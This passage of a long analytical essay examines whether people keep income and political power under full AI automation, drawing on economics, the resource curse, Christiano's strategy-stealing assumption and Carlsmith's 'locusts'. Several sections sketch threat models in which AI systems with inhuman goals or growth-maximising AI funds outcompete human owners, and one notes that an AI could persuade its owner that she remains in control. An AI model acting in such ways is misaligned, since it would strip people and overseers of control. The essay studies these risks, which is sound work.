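In 1950, Armen Alchian argued that firms can survive competition without knowing what they are doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Anyone who knew which road it was could predict where cars would still be moving later, even though none of the drivers had planned anything. Similarly, firms that happen to make a profit survive and the others run out of money. In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that the surviving firms will mostly behave as if they maximised profit, whatever their managers believe they are doing, because firms that don't will lose resources.

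These arguments threaten P5 less than they may appear to. Alchian required only that a firm make some profit to survive, so a firm with a comfortable margin could give part of it away. Friedman's argument concerns how a firm earns its profit, and its owners can still spend that profit as they like. A bakery that maximises profit and pays it all to a family that spends it on piano lessons will survive as long as it bakes good bread cheaply.

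Which owners prevail depends on how much they save. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people are more patient than others, the most patient will end up with all the capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. Suppose one household discounts the future at 2% a year and every other household at 4%. The return on capital falls as capital accumulates. Once it drops below 4%, the less patient households run down their capital to spend more, while the patient household keeps saving. The return eventually settles at 2%, with the patient household owning all the capital.

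The other households in Becker's model don't starve, because they still earn wages, but full automation could leave them with much less to live on. The winning household lives on the return from its capital forever, so it isn't a pure reinvestor either. A company run by an AI system to consume nothing would be more patient still, and would keep building machines until one more earned only enough to cover its own wear and tear.

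Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied investors who face risk. In a 1992 paper, they showed that if all investors save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of growth take over, much as AI lineages do in Lo and Zhao's model. An investor with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk can disappear. In 2006, they let investors choose how much to save. Attitudes to risk then stopped mattering, and survival depended on patience and accuracy:

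survival index = log(β) − error

Here β is how much an investor values next year's well-being relative to this year's, and the error is how far her beliefs are from the true probabilities. The investor with the highest index survives, and the share of each investor with a lower index falls towards zero.

Suppose the economy's fortunes each year depend on the toss of a fair coin. One investor has a discount factor (β) of 0.96 and knows the coin is fair. Another has a β of 0.97 but thinks the coin lands heads 57% of the time. The second investor wins in the long run, because her greater patience outweighs her mistake. If she thought the coin landed heads 58% of the time, she would lose.

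The 2006 result holds only under strict conditions. Investors must be able to bet on or insure against every event. Without such markets, an investor with false beliefs can win if those beliefs make her save more. The economy's total income must also stay within fixed limits, which a fast-growing automated economy would exceed. Hongjun Yan showed in 2008 that in a growing economy, the curvature of utility also affects which investors win. This is the γ in Jones's calculations, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. People who expect to be far richer later want to enjoy some of that wealth now. An AI system that valued its millionth machine as much as its first would not have this reason to spend early, so it would save more than an equally patient person.

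### Two owners with the same return

Suppose two owners each start with $100 billion in machines and earn the same return. One spends 1% of her wealth on people at the start of each year. The other, a fund that an AI system runs for its own growth, spends nothing. The spender's wealth relative to the fund's falls by 1% a year, whatever the return, and halves in about 69 years. Halving would take about 690 years if she spent 0.1% a year, and about 17 if she spent 4%.

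| Annual return | Fund's wealth after 69 years | Spender's wealth after 69 years | Her yearly spending on people, at first $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $392bn | $196bn | $2bn |
| 5% | $2.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $14bn |
| 10% | $72 trillion | $36 trillion | $359bn |

As long as the return is above about 1%, spending on people rises every year, even though the spender controls a shrinking share of the economy.

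She could keep pace by earning a higher return than the fund, about 11.1% if the fund earned 10%. Grilo's argument implies that serving people brings in at least that much extra, which is possible for a company whose customers can see the benefit and pay for it. A government could also close the gap by taxing the fund's wealth at 1% but not hers.

The result also depends on her spending a fixed percentage. Suppose instead that the return is 10% and she raises her $1 billion budget by 5% a year. The budget doubles about every 14 years, but her wealth still settles at 78% of the fund's. She could pay for all of this spending, for ever, by setting aside $22 billion at the start. If the budget never rose, she would keep 89%. Her wealth falls towards zero as a share of the fund's only if her spending on people grows as fast as the fund does.

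### When relative size matters

Someone else being richer matters little for things that machines can make in any quantity, such as clothes or medicines, but much more for things in limited supply, such as land. Suppose the price of land rises in step with the two owners' combined wealth. If the spender gives people 1% of her wealth a year and the return is 10%, the people's budget grows 359-fold in 69 years. The price of land grows 538-fold, so their budget buys a third less land than at first.

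The more cautious budget does worse. If it rises by 5% a year, it ends up buying less than a twentieth of the land it bought at first. The spender would have protected her own position by letting people be outbid for land. Energy would pose the same problem if its supply could not keep up with demand. People who already owned their homes and farmland wouldn't have to bid, so they would be safer as long as the law protected their property. New methods might also grow more food on each hectare, though the fund could have its own uses for the land this saved.

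Relative size matters most in war. If a defender needs only a tenth of an attacker's strength, the owner who spends 1% a year is safe from the fund for about 230 years. If attackers have the advantage, she may be in danger within decades. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) that people often tell him they are confident that war in space would favour the defender, but he doesn't share their confidence. Police and courts normally prevent war between two companies in one country, so this danger depends partly on P6.

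### What a long competition might remove

Nick Bostrom took the argument much further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He worried that competition could slowly eliminate everything that makes life worth living, even as technology kept advancing. His scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds running on computers. Anyone could copy an upload as easily as a file, so the population could grow as fast as people built computers.

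In one scenario, the uploads that multiply work all the time and have no interest in fun. In another, minds replace more and more of their own functions with standard modules that work better, until nobody is conscious. Bostrom suggests that people's taste for humour, music, dancing and conversation may have evolved partly as a way to show off, as a peacock's tail did. If minds had easier ways to prove their abilities, selection might stop favouring these pleasures.

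His remedy is global coordination through what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world government could be one. Without banning competition, it could tax those who only competed and subsidise the activities people valued, so that those who enjoyed them no longer fell behind. The coordination would have to be global because a country that did this alone would lose ground to countries that didn't. But a body powerful enough to control evolution everywhere could also become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no other country to flee to.

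Competition may already have produced a future that nobody chose. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi discusses whether the agricultural revolution is an example. Judging by their skeletons, early farmers were often shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But a field feeds more people than the same area of forest, so farmers became more numerous and spread. If this account is right, a way of life can spread across most of the world while making the average person worse off.

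### Copying the winner's strategy

One reply to Bostrom is that people who care about human welfare can compete just as ruthlessly as those who don't, and spend their winnings on it later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out this idea in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof that in games such as Hex, where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too.

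In Christiano's version, people could match anything an AI system with inhuman goals did to gain influence, as long as they had similar resources. If people began with 90% of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with roughly 90% of the influence. In the example, the spender would tell her own AI systems to reinvest everything, as the fund does, and to spend on human welfare once the competition was over.

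People would not have to be good at the work themselves. Carlsmith thinks they will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers in the long run, but that AI systems could compete on their behalf. He compares this to parents hiring a security guard to protect their children, where the guard does the work but the parents' concern directs it.

Christiano doubts that the assumption is fully true and lists ways it could fail. People may not be able to make AI systems pursue human aims as effectively as other systems pursue their own. Human bodies are fragile and need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while a rival could operate without any of these. People may care less about the distant future, and a clever opponent might talk them out of their values. He later added that some people may hand their resources to an AI system with other aims because it seems like a good idea at the time.

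Copying a strategy can also conflict with supervising it. An owner who insists on understanding every move can't use a strategy too subtle for her to understand. Christiano's answer is that she can ask her AI for something broad, such as "make me money", on condition that she stays in control of the company and its profits. The AI would then choose the moves. But she would have to trust it to judge whether she was still in control, which may be as hard to judge as the strategy.

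Caring about the result can also be a weakness in itself, as in this game. Player A can press a button that gives her a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying everything. She can also surrender, or pass the button to player B, who then has the same options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B cares only about his own victory, which is worth 3 to him. A also values her own victory at 3, but she values B's at 2 because she would rather he ran the world than see it destroyed.

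If A passes, B will press, since a 60% chance of winning beats a 50% chance. A would then get an average of 1.2. Pressing the button herself gives her 1.8, and surrendering gives her 2, so she surrenders. The players have the same moves and equal strength, but B wins because he doesn't mind the risk of destroying everything. A strategy-stealing proof does not apply to this game because the players can both lose, as they can in most real conflicts.

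Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of competition. In a negative-sum race, all the competitors would rather slow down. Two countries that both stockpile weapons, for example, would be better off with smaller arsenals. They can solve this with an agreement, though it may be hard to reach and enforce. The second kind is harder to solve, because a rival wants the race for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such rivals locusts, because they only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would not do this, since it would need the galaxy's metal. No treaty could satisfy both a locust and its neighbours, so the only defence would be to stop locusts from arising or to contain them.

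Nobody knows whether AI systems that expand for no further purpose will ever exist, but a growth-maximising AI would resemble one if its owner told it to expand and never said what the expansion was for. An investment fund, by contrast, usually has human owners who hope to spend the money one day. An agreement with them is therefore possible in principle, although they may be slow to notice that they want one.

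### How much benevolence costs

Carl Shulman, who has written on the long-term future of AI, argues that even a civilisation that cared only about expansion would gain very little from its indifference to welfare. He imagines two civilisations that start to colonise the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, while the Locusts only want to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes whenever they reach a new star.

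A probe would need an AI system, maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge. An extra instruction to start creating happy lives once the expansion is over might add a billionth to this data. The engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the data, so Shulman estimates that the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a smaller delay than a few badly placed meteorites would cause.

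Even this handicap would eventually be decisive over an infinite distance, but the race has an end because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are moving out of reach. Computers can also compare copies and correct errors, which makes the probes much less likely to evolve into something else on the way. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience.

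Shulman's numbers are guesses, but his argument shows that a group with another goal can grow almost as fast as one that only reinvests, if it doesn't spend on that goal until the end. This helps people who are alive during the race much less, because they need food, homes and medicine every year, and later spending can't make up for going without. The Eudaimonians can wait because most of the people they want to benefit don't exist yet, but Grilo's claim is about people who already do.

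Waiting also requires somebody to keep the promise to spend later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in his will, to be lent to young tradesmen and kept invested for two hundred years. In 1990, Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, and both cities spent money on public purposes. So a plan to invest first and spend later can survive for two centuries. But courts and city officials had to protect Franklin's money throughout, and the funds were far too small to tempt anyone to change the country's laws. A machine fund that had grown to half the economy would be large enough to tempt its managers to do so, especially if they had all won their jobs by reinvesting.

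### Whether competition decides everything

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that competition leaves no room for choices of this kind. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. In their view, physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people will develop, and in what order.

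Their first evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for nearly identical telephone designs on the same day. Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, tax officials, a standing army and cities laid out in grids.

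Barnett and colleagues conclude from past attempts at restraint that it fails when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as they expect full automation to do. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon, but the software spread over the internet and the policy soon collapsed. Barnett and colleagues admit that regulation has held back nuclear power, but they attribute this to substitutes such as coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They think it is too early to count the restraint on human cloning as a success, because cloning might take decades to give anyone an advantage.

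*Technocalvinism*, a guest essay by Drago, a co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, gives a detailed reply that draws on the history of technology. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although they had heavy loads to move. The Romans made a concrete so durable that engineers have only recently worked out how to reproduce it. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for years while they were uncompetitive, and they now compete with fossil fuels on cost. The Apollo programme put people on the moon long before any market would have.

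These cases show that people can change when a technology arrives and which alternatives are available, but not that they can give up a technology that would make them much richer or stronger. Drago anticipates that a determinist could answer that wheels and good concrete eventually reached Mexico City and Rome. He objects that nothing could refute a theory with no deadline. This is a fair objection to the broad claim about all technology, but the narrower claim about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages does make predictions, and some historical evidence is relevant to it.

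| Technology | Restraint | What a country could gain by ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Treaty of 1987 | Little, once substitutes existed | Use fell by about 99% |
| Human cloning | Bans in many countries | Little for decades | No confirmed case |
| Gene-edited babies | Bans in many countries | Little for decades | A Chinese court jailed the scientist who made the first |
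| Biological weapons | Treaty of 1972 | Possibly a lot, but the weapons are hard to control | Most states complied, while the Soviet Union secretly built a huge programme |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaty of 1968 | A great deal | Nine states have them |

The first three cases fit Mechanize's rule, because nobody had much to gain by acting differently from the rest. Nuclear weapons fit it less well than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Dozens of countries could probably have built them by now, but most have not, and South Africa dismantled the ones it had. Alliances, inspections and the difficulty of making the fuel all helped. So governments limited the spread even of a weapon with no substitute, though they failed to prevent its invention.

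Grilo's claim is about which AI systems multiply, so limiting the spread may be enough, even if someone builds a dangerous one. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies may be able to delay or regulate how people use a technology. AI is harder to contain than a bomb in one respect, because anyone can copy software. But training and running the most capable systems takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are easier to monitor than encryption software was.

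Kulveit's paper on gradual disempowerment describes competitive pressures much like those Mechanize describes, but he rejects Mechanize's conclusion. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he argues that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at acting together. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated today, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate action. The nuclear treaties give this some support, since no earlier century had anything like them, though it took a world war and the destruction of two cities to bring them about.

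Even if full automation were inevitable, that would not settle P5. Competition might ensure that somebody builds machines that can do every job, but it doesn't determine who owns them or how much the owners spend on people. Barnett and colleagues welcome full automation because they expect it to bring longer lives, an end to chronic pain and great material abundance. People will get those benefits only if somebody with money or power wants them to and can afford to pay for it. If economic incentives decided everything, as Mechanize's picture of the stream suggests, there would be no particular reason to expect the benefits to reach people.

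Drago thinks the best time to influence the outcome is before most jobs disappear. People who fear for their jobs will pay for AI that makes them more productive, and their demand could support companies that build tools for workers. Once enough of them have stopped earning wages, that market will shrink, and the tools may become too expensive to develop.

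## Would governments serve people whose work they no longer need?

Once most people have no wages, their purchasing power will depend largely on whether politics corrects what markets get wrong (premise P6). Several writers doubt that governments would want to help. They think states came to serve their people because they needed taxes, labour and soldiers.

### Taxes, labour and soldiers

During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, British army doctors rejected so many volunteers as unfit that politicians began to worry about children's health. In 1906 Parliament allowed local councils to pay for school meals, and in 1907 it required medical inspections in schools. Reformers had complained about hungry children for decades, and the shortage of fit soldiers helped them win these changes.

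In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the position of whoever is in charge, by voting or by revolt. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $1 million. If it taxes those earnings at 30%, it gets back twice what it spent. If machines do all paid work, it gets nothing back. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have lost its financial reason to pay them.

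Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, the average rich country got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets 75%. If governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies as much as these two rely on oil, they would depend much less on their citizens' earnings. Kulveit and colleagues expect such governments to have little reason to keep their citizens represented.

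In *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Garfinkel applies similar reasoning to the vote. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all of them were dictatorships. Other trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece. Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain the modern rise. They argue that elites accept democracy when they fear voters less or fear revolt more.

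Landowners have more to fear from voters than car makers do, because voters could divide up an estate and farm it as before, but a factory cut into pieces can't make cars. Car makers also benefit from schools, which supply them with skilled workers, and they have more to lose from unrest. Crowds gather easily in cities, mass armies put guns in the hands of ordinary people, and trouble at one supplier can stop a whole industry.

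Automation would reverse most of this. Strikes would achieve nothing, and machines could put down protests. Voters who lived on state payments might demand far more redistribution, and the rich would no longer gain from an educated public. Garfinkel thinks we may be living in a period between industrialisation and automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He would bet on its decline, but says that nobody can predict this with confidence. One commenter objected that some trends have lasted well beyond their first two centuries. Until somebody counts how many have, the commenter would put the odds nearer to even.

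The treatment of pensioners suggests that voting can protect people whose work the state doesn't need. Rich democracies spend roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions, although few pensioners work and none serve as soldiers. Pensioners do vote, and parties compete for their support. However, they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and governments still have a reason to listen to those workers because they pay taxes and can strike. No democracy has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work the state doesn't need.

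### What oil did to governments

The closest thing to such a country today is one that depends on oil revenue. A small workforce produces most of the state's income, so the government needs little from everybody else. Many researchers believe that countries like this suffer from a resource curse, which leaves them poorer, worse governed or less democratic than they would otherwise be.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for differences in income, religion and earlier government. It estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Exports of other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other crops were not. Farming employs many more people for the same value of exports and brings the state less money directly, so this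 difference is what one would expect if governments listened to people whose work they needed.

Ross also tested several explanations for oil's apparent effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on ordinary taxes, such as income and sales taxes, were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the apparent effect by 17%. Allowing for government spending or military budgets reduced it by only 6 or 7%. So the link between taxation and representation may be real, but it accounts for a small part of oil's apparent effect.

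The effect was strongest in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. His model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person starts at $800, but only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Oil could be correlated with dictatorship without causing it. A country with terrible rulers may depend on oil because nobody dares to invest in anything else. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting records as far back as 1800 and comparing each country with its own past. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its location. They found no general tendency for oil to keep dictators in power. Ross had already reported,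 in a footnote to his earlier study, that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he allowed for permanent differences between countries.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the late 1970s, but they found a pronounced curse after about 1980, even when they compared each country with its own past. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' local assets or forced them to accept worse terms. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of the larger producers.

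If Andersen and Ross are right, oil does the most political harm when the profits go straight to the government. A state that owned the leading AI systems, or relied on taxes from two or three AI companies, would be in a similar position.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a study from the Center for Global Development, found that fifteen years after a country's oil production peaked, its democracy score had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend. Countries that passed their peak after 1980 accounted for most of the rise.

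Researchers still disagree about how general the resource curse is. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region. *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* (Brooks and Kurtz, 2022) treats the question as unresolved, partly because researchers measure oil profits badly. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, a recent producer, in the way the theory predicts.

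In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries there have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning's explanation is that oil lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less reason to fear elections. This could also happen under full automation if the public owned the machines. If a few rich people owned them, any payment to the poor would have to come from those owners, who would have more reason than ever to fear elections.

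### Who shared the money

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand but were still at 109.

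*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes generous public services like Oman's to rulers' fear of rebellion. The sultan's government faced an armed rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and used services such as clinics to win people over. Oman was not a democracy, so Omanis got these services more because of the rebellion than because of voting.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work under full automation. A ruler whose AI systems could detect almost every plot, and whose drones could defeat any uprising, would have less need to buy off the population. Rulers today also depend on people to carry out their orders. An attempted coup in August 1991 collapsed soon after Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order that obedient machines would have followed.

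Norway shared its oil wealth without any threat of rebellion. Its national fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian. When Norway discovered oil in the 1960s, it already had stable elections, reliable courts, an honest civil service and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, provided that their institutions are working before most jobs disappear.

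In 1976, Alaska set up a fund for part of its oil income. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, to $1,022, and Alaska's supreme court ruled that politicians could set the amount each year. Residents have received a share of the oil money for more than forty years, but its size depends on elections.

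Neither Norway nor Alaska has had to manage without workers. Most adult Norwegians have jobs, and most of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Alaska is part of a much larger country that pays for its defence and doesn't depend on oil revenue.

### How far the comparison reaches

Full automation could weaken people's position more than oil does. Oil states still need people to run the wells, guard the pipelines and staff the ministries. Their rulers also know that the oil will run out or lose its buyers. Saudi Arabia has been trying to develop other industries while loosening some restrictions on women. Rulers who relied on AI would face no such deadline, because AI keeps improving and doesn't run out.

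However, the oil research mostly shows dictators staying in power for longer, which is how Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), states the finding. This research is much weaker evidence that a sudden source of wealth would destroy an established democracy, where people already vote and have lawyers, newspapers and political parties to defend their rights.

Machines could also make it cheap for governments to support people. If an economy grew tenfold and the government kept paying people what it does now, a social budget that takes 20% of GDP today would take only 2%. People could then live well under a government that cared very little about them, as long as land and energy didn't become too expensive. Kuwait and Qatar can provide generous services because they have so much oil money per citizen.

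Such generosity would not satisfy P6, which requires that people can correct what goes wrong. Qataris receive free health care but can't vote out their ruler. If he decided that an AI system harmful to citizens was good for the state, they would have few ways to stop him.

The benefits might also not reach people in other countries. Drago and Laine point out that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners. A country with no AI industry to tax would have to rely on the goodwill of governments that its people don't elect.

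### When machines threatened livelihoods before

Rulers have often had to choose between a new machine and the people whose work it would replace. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that for most of history they gained little from such machines and had strong reason to fear hungry crowds. According to a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for his knitting frame in 1589 because the machine would turn her subjects into beggars. Several European cities banned a loom that wove many ribbons at once.

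By the late eighteenth century, the British government supported mechanisation. Parliament made destroying mills punishable by death in 1769, and extended the penalty to destroying knitting frames in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who were smashing machinery. Frey explains that merchants and manufacturers had gained political influence, while competition with other countries had made falling behind more dangerous than riots at home. Most of the workers could not vote. Output grew, but wages hardly rose for decades.

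Workers sometimes did better when they could cause enough trouble. Threshing, which separates grain from the stalk, gave English farm labourers much of their winter work until farmers began to use machines for it. In 1830, labourers across southern England smashed these machines, burned barns and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing".

In "Rage Against the Machines" (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes with threshing machines. Those parishes were much more likely to riot. Caprettini and Voth also looked at the soil, in case farmers had bought machines in places that were already troubled. The machines were mainly useful for wheat, and parishes with good wheat soil had both more machines and more riots. Labourers rioted less where they could find other work nearby, an option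 that full automation would remove.

The courts hanged 19 rioters and sent nearly 500 people to Australia, but many farmers gave up their machines for years. The riots may also have helped extend the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men, though most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

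Elites have also blocked technology to protect themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson, in "Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective" (2006), argue that rulers worry less about losing money to a new technology than about losing power. A ruler who feels secure can let the technology spread, and one who faces strong competitors risks being replaced for stopping it. Rulers between these extremes are the most likely to block it. Emperor Francis I of Austria opposed a railway because he feared it would bring revolution. Russia had only one short railway until 1842, and began to build many more after losing the Crimean War to Britain and France.

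The outcome in most of these cases depended on how much trouble the people who stood to lose could cause and how badly rulers needed the technology to keep up with other countries. Sympathy for workers was rarely enough. Full automation would reduce the trouble ordinary people could cause and would probably increase the need to keep up.

Acemoglu and Robinson's argument offers some support for P1. Presidents and generals don't want to lose their jobs to machines, so they have a selfish reason to stop AI systems from making major decisions. But they would have no such reason to resist obedient AI that made them more secure and everyone else less necessary.

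### Rivalry between states

Rivalry can also select among governments, because those that fall too far behind may lose influence, territory or even independence. Drago and Laine describe a model from "Anarchy as Architect" (McInnes et al., 2024) in which a society can last only if it is strong enough to compete with others. A new technology can improve life by making a good society stronger, but if it strengthens a worse one, it can force governments to adopt harsher policies.

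Industrial technology mostly rewarded states for having healthy, educated people, who could build better factories and larger armies. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, when millions of them had served in the First World War. Under full automation, a state might be strong if it spent almost everything on machines.

A country that spends on its people could fall behind, as the owner who competed with the fund did. Suppose two countries start out equal and spend the same share of output on defence. One taxes its machines heavily to support its people and grows by 8% a year, while the other grows by 10%. If a defender needs at least half an attacker's strength, the first country is safe for about 38 years. It could stay safe for longer by spending a larger share on defence, but that would leave less for its people or slow its growth further.

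David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that the same pressure could weaken civil liberties. A government can tolerate protesters who block roads if most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing but free time, and could raise their incomes only by demanding larger state payments, protest might become constant. Governments that suppressed it would have an advantage over those that didn't. Duvenaud expects that even if every party promised to keep humans in charge, competition would force whichever party won to break the promise.

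Part of his argument assumes that groups compete for shares of a fixed sum, so each has a reason to want the others silenced. He concedes that people might persuade the government to pay everyone more. They would then have a reason to campaign together, and a fast-growing economy would make this easier.

### Treaties, leads and what voters want

States can make treaties to limit their rivalry, as they did with nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI could restrict automated weapons or set a minimum tax on AI profits, so that countries could support their people without falling behind their rivals. More than 130 countries agreed to a similar tax in 2021, under which large companies would pay at least 15% on their profits wherever they operated. But in 2025 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the plan after the United States threatened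 to retaliate. A treaty on AI taxes would also need the consent of the countries with the most AI companies, and those countries would have the most to lose from it.

It may help that only a few countries can build the most capable systems. Two or three governments can reach an agreement more easily than two hundred, and can check one another's data centres more thoroughly. A country with a large lead can also slow down for a year without being overtaken. But when two countries are close, neither can safely slow down alone, and their people would have to hope that the governments trusted each other. Even a large lead only allows a government to spend more on its people, and somebody still has to make it do so.

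Voters could do that. They don't want to lose a war, so they may accept heavy spending on AI for defence while insisting that the government use the rest for their benefit. A democracy could then be strong and still serve its people. Voters might even be better than generals at noticing when more weapons no longer made them safer. This reply holds only if their votes still count, which Garfinkel doubts.

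Rivalry has also been less ruthless in recent decades than the theory suggests. Many European countries, protected by their alliances, spent less than 2% of GDP on defence for years and far more on pensions and health care. Since 1945, hardly any internationally recognised state has permanently disappeared through conquest. A country can therefore fall some way behind its rivals and survive. How far it could safely fall behind in an automated world depends on whether AI makes attack easier than defence and whether its allies still have a reason to protect it.

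## What voters and governments have chosen so far

In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, but their president refused to slow it down. Most leading AI companies are American, so this dispute is a good test of P6, the premise that politics corrects what markets get wrong.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% called it too fast, including 54% of Republicans, and 8% called it too slow. Pew had asked a similar question in February and let people say they weren't sure. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 16% did so, but 63% still said "too quickly", so the result doesn't seem to depend on forcing people to give an opinion.

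About eight in ten people in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But most also rated economic growth as highly important.

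Voters strongly favour protection over innovation when pollsters make them choose. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% would put protecting the public interest first and 19% would put promoting innovation first, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). But few people will say they are against the public interest, and the question didn't include what they might have to give up for that protection.

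People also expect AI to take jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, and 5% expected more. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned than excited about AI, although most of them use chatbots. They may find the tools useful but worry about the wider effects, or they may feel unable to stop, like the students who wished TikTok didn't exist. In either case, a company could not learn from its subscriber numbers alone what these customers wanted from politicians.

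Some of the public's goals for AI are hard to achieve together. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people want AI to slow down but few want it to stop, partly because they think the United States must develop it faster than China does. In a close race, slowing down while staying ahead would probably require an agreement with China, but voters in the Fox News poll split almost evenly on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act alone (49%).

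### The November elections

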